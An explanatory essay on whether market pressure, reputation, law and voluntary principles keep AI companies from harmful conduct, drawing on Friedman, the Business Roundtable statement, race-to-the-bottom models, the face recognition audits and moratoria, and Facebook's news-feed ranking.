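# Do markets and corporate principles keep AI companies from building harmful systems?

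## The claim that companies act on public values, and the arguments about it

Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems and largely decide for themselves how much to test them before release, who may use them and for what. Some people believe that large companies act broadly in line with public values even when nobody orders them to, because a company that harms people loses customers, staff, reputation or court cases, and because many companies have principles of their own. Others think these pressures are weak, or even encourage harmful choices, in the cases where the harm would be greatest.

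The argument is much older than AI. In *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, Zingales traces it at least to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd took opposite sides in the *Harvard Law Review*. On the shareholder view, managers should run a company for its owners, while on the stakeholder view they also owe something to employees, customers, suppliers and the communities where the company operates.

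To test the claim on AI companies, we can call a company aligned if its decisions follow what the affected public, including people who are not its customers, would accept on reflection. The claim is that large companies are mostly aligned, and that when one strays, the consequences are serious enough to bring it back. The standard includes non-customers because a company can please everyone who pays it and still harm other people.

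### Four ways that harm could cost a company

Customers are the most familiar source of pressure. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out the standard economic reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safety, they refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it. A company that expects to keep selling for years will then invest in safety out of self-interest.

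A company's reputation matters to more people than its customers. After a scandal, journalists write about it, recruits go elsewhere and employees protest or resign. These reactions could matter more in AI than in most industries, because AI developers depend on researchers who are hard to replace. Askell and her co-authors observed that technology workers had already shown they care about the social effects of what they build.

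Law adds a third kind of pressure. Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, and regulators can ban a product or fine its maker.

The remaining mechanism is the company's own principles, usually expressed as voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires and no outside body can enforce. Some AI founders have gone further by changing the company's legal form, for instance to a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, they did so because they doubted the traditional profit motive.

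One mechanism can work where another fails. A company may fear a lawsuit even if its buyers notice no problem, or fear its own engineers' reaction even if no law applies. An objection to one mechanism therefore doesn't refute the claim unless the others fail in the same cases.

### Friedman, the Roundtable and LeCun

The economist Milton Friedman, probably the best-known defender of companies that pursue profit, thought talk of a corporate conscience was a mistake. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that only people can have responsibilities, and that an executive is an employee of the owners whose job is to make them as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", by which he meant both law and ethical custom. Elrick and Thies complain that readers tend to reduce the argument to its headline and overlook this condition, which for Friedman also ruled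 out deception and fraud.

Friedman's main reason was political. When an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, the money comes from shareholders, from customers through higher prices, or from employees through lower wages. The executive has in effect raised a tax and chosen how to spend it, without being elected to do either. Friedman also doubted, on practical grounds, that being good at making and selling a product qualifies anyone to fight inflation or poverty.

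Friedman therefore strongly supported law and well-informed customers, and opposed the idea that a company's principles should bind it. He also expected customers and staff to punish a company whose executive makes them pay for good works. He wrote that they can desert to competitors that are "less scrupulous". If he was right, a careful AI developer whose product costs more or arrives later could lose customers and staff to less careful rivals.

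Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, took the opposite view in August 2019, when it announced that 181 chief executives had signed a new statement on the purpose of a corporation (Business Roundtable, 2019). The statement replaced wording, in use since 1997, that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. *Purpose of a Corporation* commits its signatories to deliver value to customers, invest in employees, deal fairly with suppliers, support their communities (including by protecting the environment) and generate long-term value for shareholders. It describes the long-term interests of all these groups as "inseparable".

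Most of the argument depends on whether stakeholders' interests are inseparable. If they are, principles cost a company little, since looking after everyone will also benefit its owners in the end. Business Roundtable later explained that the best chief executives had long worked this way and had signed partly to express it better in public. But the signatories gave no rule for what to do when interests conflict, for instance when a profitable product harms people who have no dealings with the company. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita criticised this denial of trade-offs in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020).

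The best-known version from within AI comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was chief AI scientist at Facebook when he made the argument in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records his online exchange with other researchers about whether advanced AI would be hard to control. LeCun compared laws to changes in an objective function, the score that engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise. He wrote that laws "create extrinsic terms in our objective functions", so that a person who wants money also aims not to steal, in order to avoid punishment. He argued that societies have for millennia done the same for corporations and governments, which he called super-human entities.

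In remarks to Axios that The Mary Sue reprinted, LeCun described most companies as neither good nor evil, "just maximizing profits", with rules and laws to stop the economy "from going haywire". In the 2019 exchange, he conceded that correcting corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. He said society needs a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear.

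Friedman and LeCun rely mainly on law, while the Roundtable's signatories rely mainly on the company's long-run interests. Neither position requires a company to act against its own interest.

### Where the mechanisms give way

The most basic objection concerns externalities, which are harms a product causes to people who neither make nor buy it. Friedman's ideal market rests on unanimity, meaning that every exchange is voluntary and anyone who does not benefit can stay out. A person downwind of a factory cannot opt out of its pollution. Friedman accepted that unanimity is not always feasible and that some decisions must go through politics, so his doctrine leaves the protection of these people to law.

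AI can harm people other than those who make or buy it in many ways. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, where bias is more likely to hurt the accused than the agency that bought the tool. The workers who lose jobs to automation may not be the people who gain from it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are so diffuse that a court could not easily assign them to one company. Others may fall on future generations, who cannot sue the companies responsible or stop buying their products.

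Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the same point to LeCun in LeCun's own vocabulary. Russell wrote in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that an externality is something left out of a system's objective and damaged as the system pursues that objective. A government can measure and tax the damage from air pollution, unless the polluter is too powerful. But Russell thought it was very hard to work out the cost of changes in what people believe and want. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, went considerably beyond what LeCun was defending when he suggested in the same exchange that governments should penalise companies that hurt the common good even when they break no explicit law.

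The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that firms should not profit from market failures, including externalities, even where the law lets them. In his view, society permits firms to seek profit because competition tends to produce efficient results, but competition does this only under certain conditions, such as informed buyers and prices that reflect the full cost of production. A firm that makes its money from the failure of those conditions loses the justification for seeking profit. The standard is stricter than obeying the law but much less demanding than general benevolence. It is still only a principle, so a firm that ignores it faces no penalty unless one of the other mechanisms imposes one.

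An airline passenger cannot inspect the flight software, and an AI company's customer is in much the same position. AI is also harder to assess because even specialists struggle to explain why a neural network produced a given output. Askell and her co-authors conclude that buyers who cannot tell a risky system from a safe one cannot adjust what they pay. Buyers could wait to see how many accidents a system causes after release, but this is a poor plan if the accidents are large. The developer may not know how risky the system is either. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it means well, and a poorly informed regulator may as easily be too strict as too lax.

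Friedman's "rules of the game" restrain a company only if somebody else sets them, but large companies spend a lot of money to influence those who do. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, describes a long post in which LeCun himself treated control of AI by a few powerful companies as a far bigger threat than the doomsday scenarios, and accused the heads of rival companies of lobbying for that control. If he was right, AI companies have helped write the law that is supposed to correct them. Companies can also move, which gives governments a reason to compete for them with looser rules.

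Two science-fiction writers have used the comparison between companies and machines to criticize companies. In a 2017 essay, Ted Chiang observed that the feared AI that pursues one goal and wrecks everything else resembles the way technology companies already pursue growth. In a talk the same year, Charles Stross described corporations as old, slow AIs. Taken literally, the comparison goes too far, because a company consists of people who can object, leak documents or quit. Askell and her co-authors model companies as pure profit-seekers to examine a worst case, but they say they do not find this plausible as a description and warn that treating companies that way can be self-fulfilling. The comparison still clarifies the disagreement with LeCun. Both sides think a company follows its objective, but they differ over how reliably and how soon outsiders can change that objective.

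History gives some support to each side. *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023) answers a later version of LeCun's argument by citing the East India Company, an early large corporation that acquired armies and came to rule a sizeable part of humanity. A defender of LeCun can reply that corporate law improved and companies no longer do this, but that reply assumes there is time to improve. One reader of Mowshowitz's post remarked that regulators chase one kind of corporate misconduct after another, which has been tolerable because none so far has killed everyone. Liability has the same weakness, since a company can pay no more than it owns and a court can act only if it survives the accident.

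### What the Roundtable signatories did

The 2019 statement is a rare case of a large public promise that can be checked against the record. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita reported that they first asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, one named its board of directors. Boards normally approve major changes of direction, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the chief executives did not regard signing as one.

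In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) followed 128 listed American signatories of the statement for two years. Of these, 105 updated their corporate governance guidelines, the documents in which boards usually say whom they serve. Nine changed the language on corporate purpose. Fifty-seven, including Apple and Amazon, kept wording that commits directors to the interests of shareholders and mentions no other group. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals on how to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most replied that signing had not required any change. Most of the guidelines tied directors' pay to company stock, and none tied it to any measure of how stakeholders fared.

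Martin Lipton, a corporate adviser, called this method "a farce", according to Curation Corp's *Do corporations care?*. He objected that documents do not show what companies do in practice, and offered counterexamples such as General Motors' work on gender equality and Nike's on recycling in its supply chain. He has a point about documents, because we would expect few changes to them if the best companies already treated stakeholders well, as the Roundtable maintains. But his examples are hand-picked, and resolving the dispute would require systematic data on companies' conduct.

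*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 listed signatories with other firms, weighted to resemble them in size and industry. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties. Their carbon emissions were no better than those of their peers and sometimes worse. They also spent more on lobbying and received more in targeted government subsidies. None of this improved relative to their peers after they signed. The follow-up was short, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge, and they found no such gap for the companies that signed later. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the signatories had been model employers and neighbours all along.

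A few results are more favourable to the companies. *The illusion of stakeholder governance* (Camastra, Coniglio and Blasotti, 2025) examined the governance documents of 39 signatories over five years and found that a minority had taken real steps, while most still organised themselves around shareholder value. *Stock market response to the statement on the purpose of a corporation* (Glambosky, Jory and Ngo, 2023) found that investors reacted positively to the 163 listed signatories in its sample. That could mean investors expected better treatment of stakeholders to pay off, but it could equally mean they expected good publicity at no cost.

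Critics of AI companies use the term "ethics washing" for publishing ethical principles to win trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Friedman wrote about "hypocritical window dressing" in 1970, although he felt unable to condemn it where it served the owners. There is some evidence that it works. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that commercial rating agencies scored the signatories as more attentive to stakeholders than their peers, despite the signatories' worse compliance record. They suspect that signing also helped to divert regulators' attention, but say that they could not test this. The evidence that companies' conduct stayed the same is much better than the evidence about their motives. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that the damage does not depend on motive, because a promise that people believe can draw effort away from laws that would protect them.

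### Two firms and a choice

A small example shows why a company run by decent people might still cut corners. Two firms are about to release similar products, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 5. If both are fast, each earns 3, because both spent money on rushing and neither got ahead. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and earns 7, while the careful one earns 1. Every fast release costs outsiders 6.

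| Choices | Firm A earns | Firm B earns | Cost to outsiders | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| A fast, B careful | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| A careful, B fast | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Both fast | 3 | 3 | 12 | −6 |

Firms A and B each choose to be fast or careful. If B is careful, A earns 7 by being fast and 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 3 by being fast and 1 by being careful. A earns 2 more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose to be fast and earn 3 each, although they would earn 5 each if both were careful. Total welfare falls from 10 to −6. This is a race to the bottom, in which each company takes less care because its rivals would gain if it did not.

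The temptation to release fast is worth exactly 2, so anything that lowers the payoff of a fast release by more than 2, relative to a careful one, makes being careful the better choice. Suppose each fast release carries a liability charge of 3. A lone fast firm then earns 4, less than the 5 it would get by being careful. When both firms are fast, each earns 0, less than the 1 it would get by being the only careful firm. The charge can therefore be well below the harm of 6 and still deter fast releases. If courts make a firm pay the full 6 but catch only some offenders, they need to catch more than one in three to have the same effect.

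A premium for visibly careful firms also removes the incentive to race. If buyers pay a careful firm 3 extra, it earns 8 against a careful rival and 4 against a fast one, while a fast firm would earn 7 and 3. This is the mechanism behind the hope for a race to the top, in which one company's safer practice wins customers or staff and rivals copy it. It works only if buyers care about harm to other people and can tell which firms are careful. If a fast firm can collect the same premium by publishing a set of principles, going fast again earns 2 more than being careful, and the race continues. Ethics washing therefore makes matters worse by removing the extra reward for being careful.

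A firm's principles can be put in the same terms, as the weight it gives to harm to outsiders. A fast release adds 2 to the firm's profit and 6 to that harm, so the firm will choose to be careful if it counts a dollar of harm as more than a third of a dollar of profit. But if only one of the two firms has such principles, it earns 1 while its rival earns 7. Outsiders still gain from its restraint, since one fast release harms them less than two. Friedman asked whether shareholders would accept this for long.

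Askell and colleagues analyse a general version of this game, with variables in place of the numbers. A firm's willingness to be careful depends on the payoffs and on the probability, p, that it assigns to its rival being careful. With the numbers above, being careful is worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, and being fast is worth 7p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 4p. Being fast is worth 2 more at every value of p, so trust alone does not make a firm careful. Trust can help if a firm gains less by exploiting it. If a lone fast firm earned only 4, being fast would be worth 3 + p, and a firm that put its rival's chance of being careful above two thirds would be careful too.

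They list five things that make cooperation likelier: trust, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller gain for one that is fast alone, and a worse result when everyone is fast. Cooperation is also likelier when the two firms meet repeatedly. If each answers a fast release with fast releases from then on, the first firm to release fast gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round. Staying careful is more profitable as long as the firm values a profit in the next round more than half as much as the same profit now. This assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, which is often not the case in AI safety.

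The example makes self-regulation easier than it might be, because both firms would prefer that both were careful. If speed had been good for the industry and bad only for outsiders, the firms would have had nothing to gain from an agreement. Even an agreement that benefits the firms may need outside enforcement. Askell and her co-authors note that the nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's self-regulation scheme, possibly because a government regulator backs it. They similarly argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, have avoided a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard.

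An earlier model, which includes no outsiders, gives a bleaker result. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

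When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. At safety level s and enmity e, winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, it follows 80 percent of the time. If two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the risk disappears.

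The teams in this model cut safety even though they would suffer the disaster along with everyone else. So a company's fear of its own ruin may not be enough to keep it careful, at least if it also dreads a rival's victory. Knowledge also increases the risk. In the two-team case with μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and it is also two thirds if every team knows every team's capability. This is consistent with the argument for informing buyers, which concerns information about a product's safety rather than a rival's progress. Transparency can therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on what is revealed.

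Both analyses assume that being first is worth a lot. Askell and colleagues concede it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think latecomers often do better. If the first-mover advantage is weak, the 7 in the table shrinks, and so does the temptation. We cannot tell from the example how large the temptation is for a real company in a given year, or whether the threat of a lawsuit or a staff walkout outweighs it.

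### Four questions for a promise

That can only be answered by looking at cases, and the arguments above suggest what to ask about each. What did the company promise, and was the wording exact enough for an outsider to recognise a breach? What would the company have lost by keeping the promise, given what rivals were doing? Keeping a promise shows very little about a company's principles if the company loses nothing by it. Could a court, a regulator, a large customer, the board or the company's own staff enforce the promise, and did they have the information to do so? And what happened when the company stood to lose a lot by keeping it?

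## Face recognition after public audits and sales bans

Face analysis software provides some of the best evidence for the claim. In 2018 two researchers publicly named three companies whose products made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and within months all three had released better versions. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or limited their sales of face recognition to police, but police forces kept buying it from other suppliers.

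### What happened to the companies that auditors named

The 2018 audit tested gender classification, in which software labels the person in a photograph male or female. Face recognition, which matches a photograph to a particular person, is a different task, but companies sold gender classification in larger packages of face-analysis tools.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that about 80 percent of the people in one existing test set and 86 percent in another had lighter skin, so a product could score well on either while failing on people the set barely included. The researchers therefore built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that elect many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three darker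 types as "darker" and the other three as "lighter". Women made up 45 percent of the new set and people with darker skin 46 percent.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The table shows the percentage of each group that the software mislabelled.

| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Everyone |
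|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 12.1 |

An error rate of a third is very poor, since a coin toss would mislabel half of any group. A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known about it. The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and skin types varied widely. They checked this because some of the African parliaments published lower-quality portraits, which could have explained the gap. Every mistake Microsoft's software made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. Gebru was working for Microsoft when the paper came out, and Google later dismissed her.

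Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then examined whether naming the companies had made a difference. The three had received the results privately in December 2017, about two months before the auditors named them publicly. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii, which makes Face++, after 190. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and a small company called Kairos. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7 to 17.0 percent at IBM, from 20.8 to 1.5 percent at Microsoft and from 34.5 to 4.1 percent at Megvii. It was 31.4 percent at Amazon and 22.5 percent at Kairos, although neither company's software mislabelled any lighter-skinned men.

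Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't tell whether the companies named in the audit improved faster than those two. The named companies might also have updated their products without the audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their new versions, and Amazon had the money to make the same repairs. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because each could expect customers to compare it with the rest. In the two-firm example, a public test like this would let buyers reward the careful firm.

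The companies also had little to lose by fixing their systems. The repair lowered their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, giving every customer a more accurate product. In this case the interests of customers and outsiders coincided, as the Business Roundtable's signatories say they generally do.

Even so, the repair needed outside checking. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. The auditors counted all the answers and got 17.0 percent. IBM also reduced its errors partly by compiling a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs, which harmed the people pictured because they had never agreed to help train face recognition.

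Better gender classification did not mean better identification either. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Greater accuracy would answer only one of the objections to face recognition, since a system that never makes a mistake is also better at identifying everyone at a demonstration. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police whether or not it is fully accurate.

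### Three promises in June 2020

By then, critics had begun to question whether companies should sell face recognition to police at all. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling its face recognition service, Rekognition, to police forces, and it led a coalition that pressed the company to stop. The ACLU (2020) noted that Amazon resisted for two years before giving way. Investors also pressed the company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* records that shareholders voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance on 27 May 2020. Two days earlier, a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd, and protests against police violence were spreading across the country.

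IBM acted first. On 8 June, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software and opposed the technology's use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). IBM also said it would stop developing and researching the technology (Peters, *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, 2020). The promise had no end date and sounded like the strongest of the three, but it depended on the term "general purpose", which an outsider would have struggled to define.

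Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, hoping Congress would write rules in the meantime. Groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children could keep using it, and the moratorium did not apply to customers outside the police. The next day Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling face recognition to police and had no plans to until there was a national law (remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The ACLU soon published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell face recognition to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

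None of the three companies seems to have given up much money, though they did give up police contracts that might have grown. A person familiar with IBM's business told CNBC that face recognition brought in little revenue. Amazon had never disclosed how many police forces used Rekognition, according to The Nation Thailand's *Amazon bans police use of its facial-recognition technology for a year*, but one of the best-known users, a sheriff's office in Oregon, told the Washington Post in 2019 that its searches cost about $7 a month. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2020) that Amazon's pause was "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Greer predicted that Amazon would use the year to improve its software and lobby for rules that let it profit.

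In May 2021 Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely, which the ACLU (2021) welcomed. The decision counts in the company's favour, since the protests had died down and no law required it. In 2022 Microsoft also restricted face recognition to approved customers and withdrew the gender classification feature that the auditors had tested. In 2024 it barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Congress has still not passed the law that Smith said he was waiting for.

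IBM's promise turned out to be the least restrictive. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would match faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. The contract may well be consistent with IBM's letter to Congress, but it is hard to reconcile with what most readers would have understood the letter to mean in June 2020, when the complaint was about police.

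Amazon faced a similar question in November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a Guardian investigation into the Israeli military's use of Rekognition. The investigation drew on leaked documents and military sources. A military department reportedly told Amazon in early 2024 that it was uploading 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for a face recognition project. Soldiers had taken many such photographs at checkpoints. The military reportedly used Rekognition early in the war to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. It declined to discuss its contracts.

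Amazon's 2020 moratorium applied to police forces, so this use by an army would not break it. But the people in the photographs had no more say than an American suspect would, and the exemption shows how little the moratorium covered. Amazon's cloud division said that it had no "visibility" into the work its customers run. If that is true of customers in general, Amazon also can't easily tell whether a police force is respecting the moratorium, and must rely largely on customers to obey its terms. A group of Amazon employees responded with a petition asking the company to investigate and to stop selling face recognition to Israel (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*).

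### Clearview AI and the customers who remained

Clearview AI built its face recognition database by copying photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. An officer uploads a picture, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that Clearview had gathered more than 3 billion images and that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the database had grown to 30 billion images and that US police had run nearly a million searches. Those are the company's own figures, but Miami's police confirmed to the BBC that they used Clearview for every type of crime.

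Clearview was already growing before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew in June 2020, so their withdrawal did not create it. Older suppliers such as NEC and Idemia were also selling to governments. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers and reported that 20 of them owned or used face recognition. A police force that lost access to Amazon's Rekognition could turn to many other suppliers, including Clearview, which was less scrupulous about where it got its pictures. The three companies' withdrawal may therefore have done very little to protect the people whom police search for.

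Demand has continued into 2026. The Bureau of Indian Affairs announced plans to buy six Clearview accounts for missing-person cases without inviting other bids. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) found that the bureau had already been running the software for months. Techdirt lists Clearview among the suppliers that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) pays. Clearview is also working on a prototype that would use a person's face to automatically research their background, online identity and associates (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*).

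Some of this work would probably have wide public support. Clearview AI's press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) describes an operation with a child protection group that located 34 missing children and teenagers, and Amazon made an exception for the same kind of search. The press release does not show how many of them would have been found anyway. However, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. That count covers all suppliers but includes only cases that became public.

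Clearview has faced much more pressure from regulators than from damage to its reputation. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. Britain's regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview is still fighting that case. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argues its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business. Deletion threatens Clearview more than fines do, because a company with no European offices can resist fines for years but would have little to sell without its photographs.

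The most effective law in the United States was Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy act, which lets individuals sue companies that collect their faceprints without consent. The ACLU used it to obtain a 2022 settlement that bars Clearview from selling its database to most private businesses nationwide and from serving Illinois police for five years. The settlement did not restrict sales to police in other states, so it made Clearview more dependent on police, the customers civil liberties groups worry about most.

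In 2025, a judge approved a settlement in a separate class action against Clearview. The company could not afford to pay damages to everyone whose face it had collected, so the settlement was worth 23 percent of the company, a share the parties valued at about $52 million. This gives the people harmed a financial interest in Clearview's growth, even though liability is supposed to make harmful products less profitable.

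### Whether the pauses bought time for law

So far the record fits the view that concern for reputation can lead companies to fix a measurable defect, but not to end a use that paying customers want. The companies' defenders argue that the pauses were never meant to end police use. Amazon said it wanted to give Congress time to legislate. On this view, we should judge the promises by the laws that followed.

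Congress has not passed a law halting federal use of face recognition, though members first introduced a bill to do so in June 2020. The latest version, from 25 September 2026, would ban federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and withhold some grants from states without matching bans, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). Agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised them, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026).

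Cities and states did more, but many had started earlier. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019. Boston followed in June 2020, and Portland, Oregon, extended its ban to many private businesses that September. Massachusetts and Maine then passed laws restricting police searches. Some places soon loosened their rules. Virginia all but banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again under conditions in 2022, and New Orleans relaxed its ban the same year. In New York, the campaign group S.T.O.P. has welcomed Mayor Zohran Mamdani's support for a bill to keep face recognition out of businesses open to the public.

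Greer's warning about lobbying also has some support. In March 2020, Washington State passed a law that permits police to use face recognition subject to testing, reporting and, for some uses, a warrant. Its sponsor in the state senate worked for Microsoft, and Smith praised the result. The law is stricter than the rules in most states, which had none. But Microsoft, which refused to sell face recognition to police without a national law, had also helped to promote a model for one that would allow those sales.

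The European Union has gone furthest. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its database. The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. Police may still search for a face in recorded footage under certain conditions. European officials had been considering such rules before June 2020, and there is little sign that three American companies' sales policies influenced the rules.

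A more basic weakness in the argument about buying time is that a pause gives legislators time only if police stop using face recognition in the meantime, and police did not stop. Longer reliance on the tool will also make it harder for a legislature to take it away. By November 2026, Merseyside Police in England were preparing to use live face recognition in Liverpool, and London's Metropolitan Police had given phone-based face recognition to 100 officers, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026). In the United States, Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported that ICE planned to share its own face recognition tool with thousands of police officers.

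Courts may now be setting some of the limits that Congress has not. In 2024 Detroit settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a false match, and agreed to stop arresting people based on a match alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to grant immunity to a detective who had made such an arrest, Crow's Nest reports, so the detective can be held personally liable. The ACLU filed two more wrongful-arrest suits in 2026, in Maryland and Florida. These cases make careless use more expensive for the buyer whichever company supplied the software, which no single supplier's promise could do.

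Amazon's products show the same difference between a promise and a law. In December 2025 its subsidiary Ring began offering face recognition for home doorbells in the United States. The owner can label familiar visitors, and the camera scans the faces of people who come to the door, including delivery workers and neighbours who have not agreed to this. Amazon did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, which have biometric privacy laws.

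## Facebook's news feed and the company's own research

When Microsoft, IBM and Megvii repaired their face analysis software, they gave every paying customer a better product. Facebook, which renamed its parent company Meta in October 2021, faced a harder choice. Its own researchers proposed changes to the news feed that might have made people use it less, but nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020 came from advertisers paying for the attention of the people who read the feed.

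In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement (user activity such as clicks, comments and shares). He presented this as a sacrifice that would benefit users' well-being and, in the long run, the business. Outsiders could not have said exactly what would break this promise, and no outside body could enforce it.

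Facebook also had a less publicised reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

### How the feed puts posts in order

Each day, Facebook has far more posts it could show a user than the user will read. For each post, a machine-learning model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that people at the company have chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.

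When Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, explained the change to the public, he described the predictions in general terms. The weights became public in 2021, when journalists obtained internal documents. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives these values for 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
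| Reshare | 5 |
| Comment, group message or reply to a public event | 15 |
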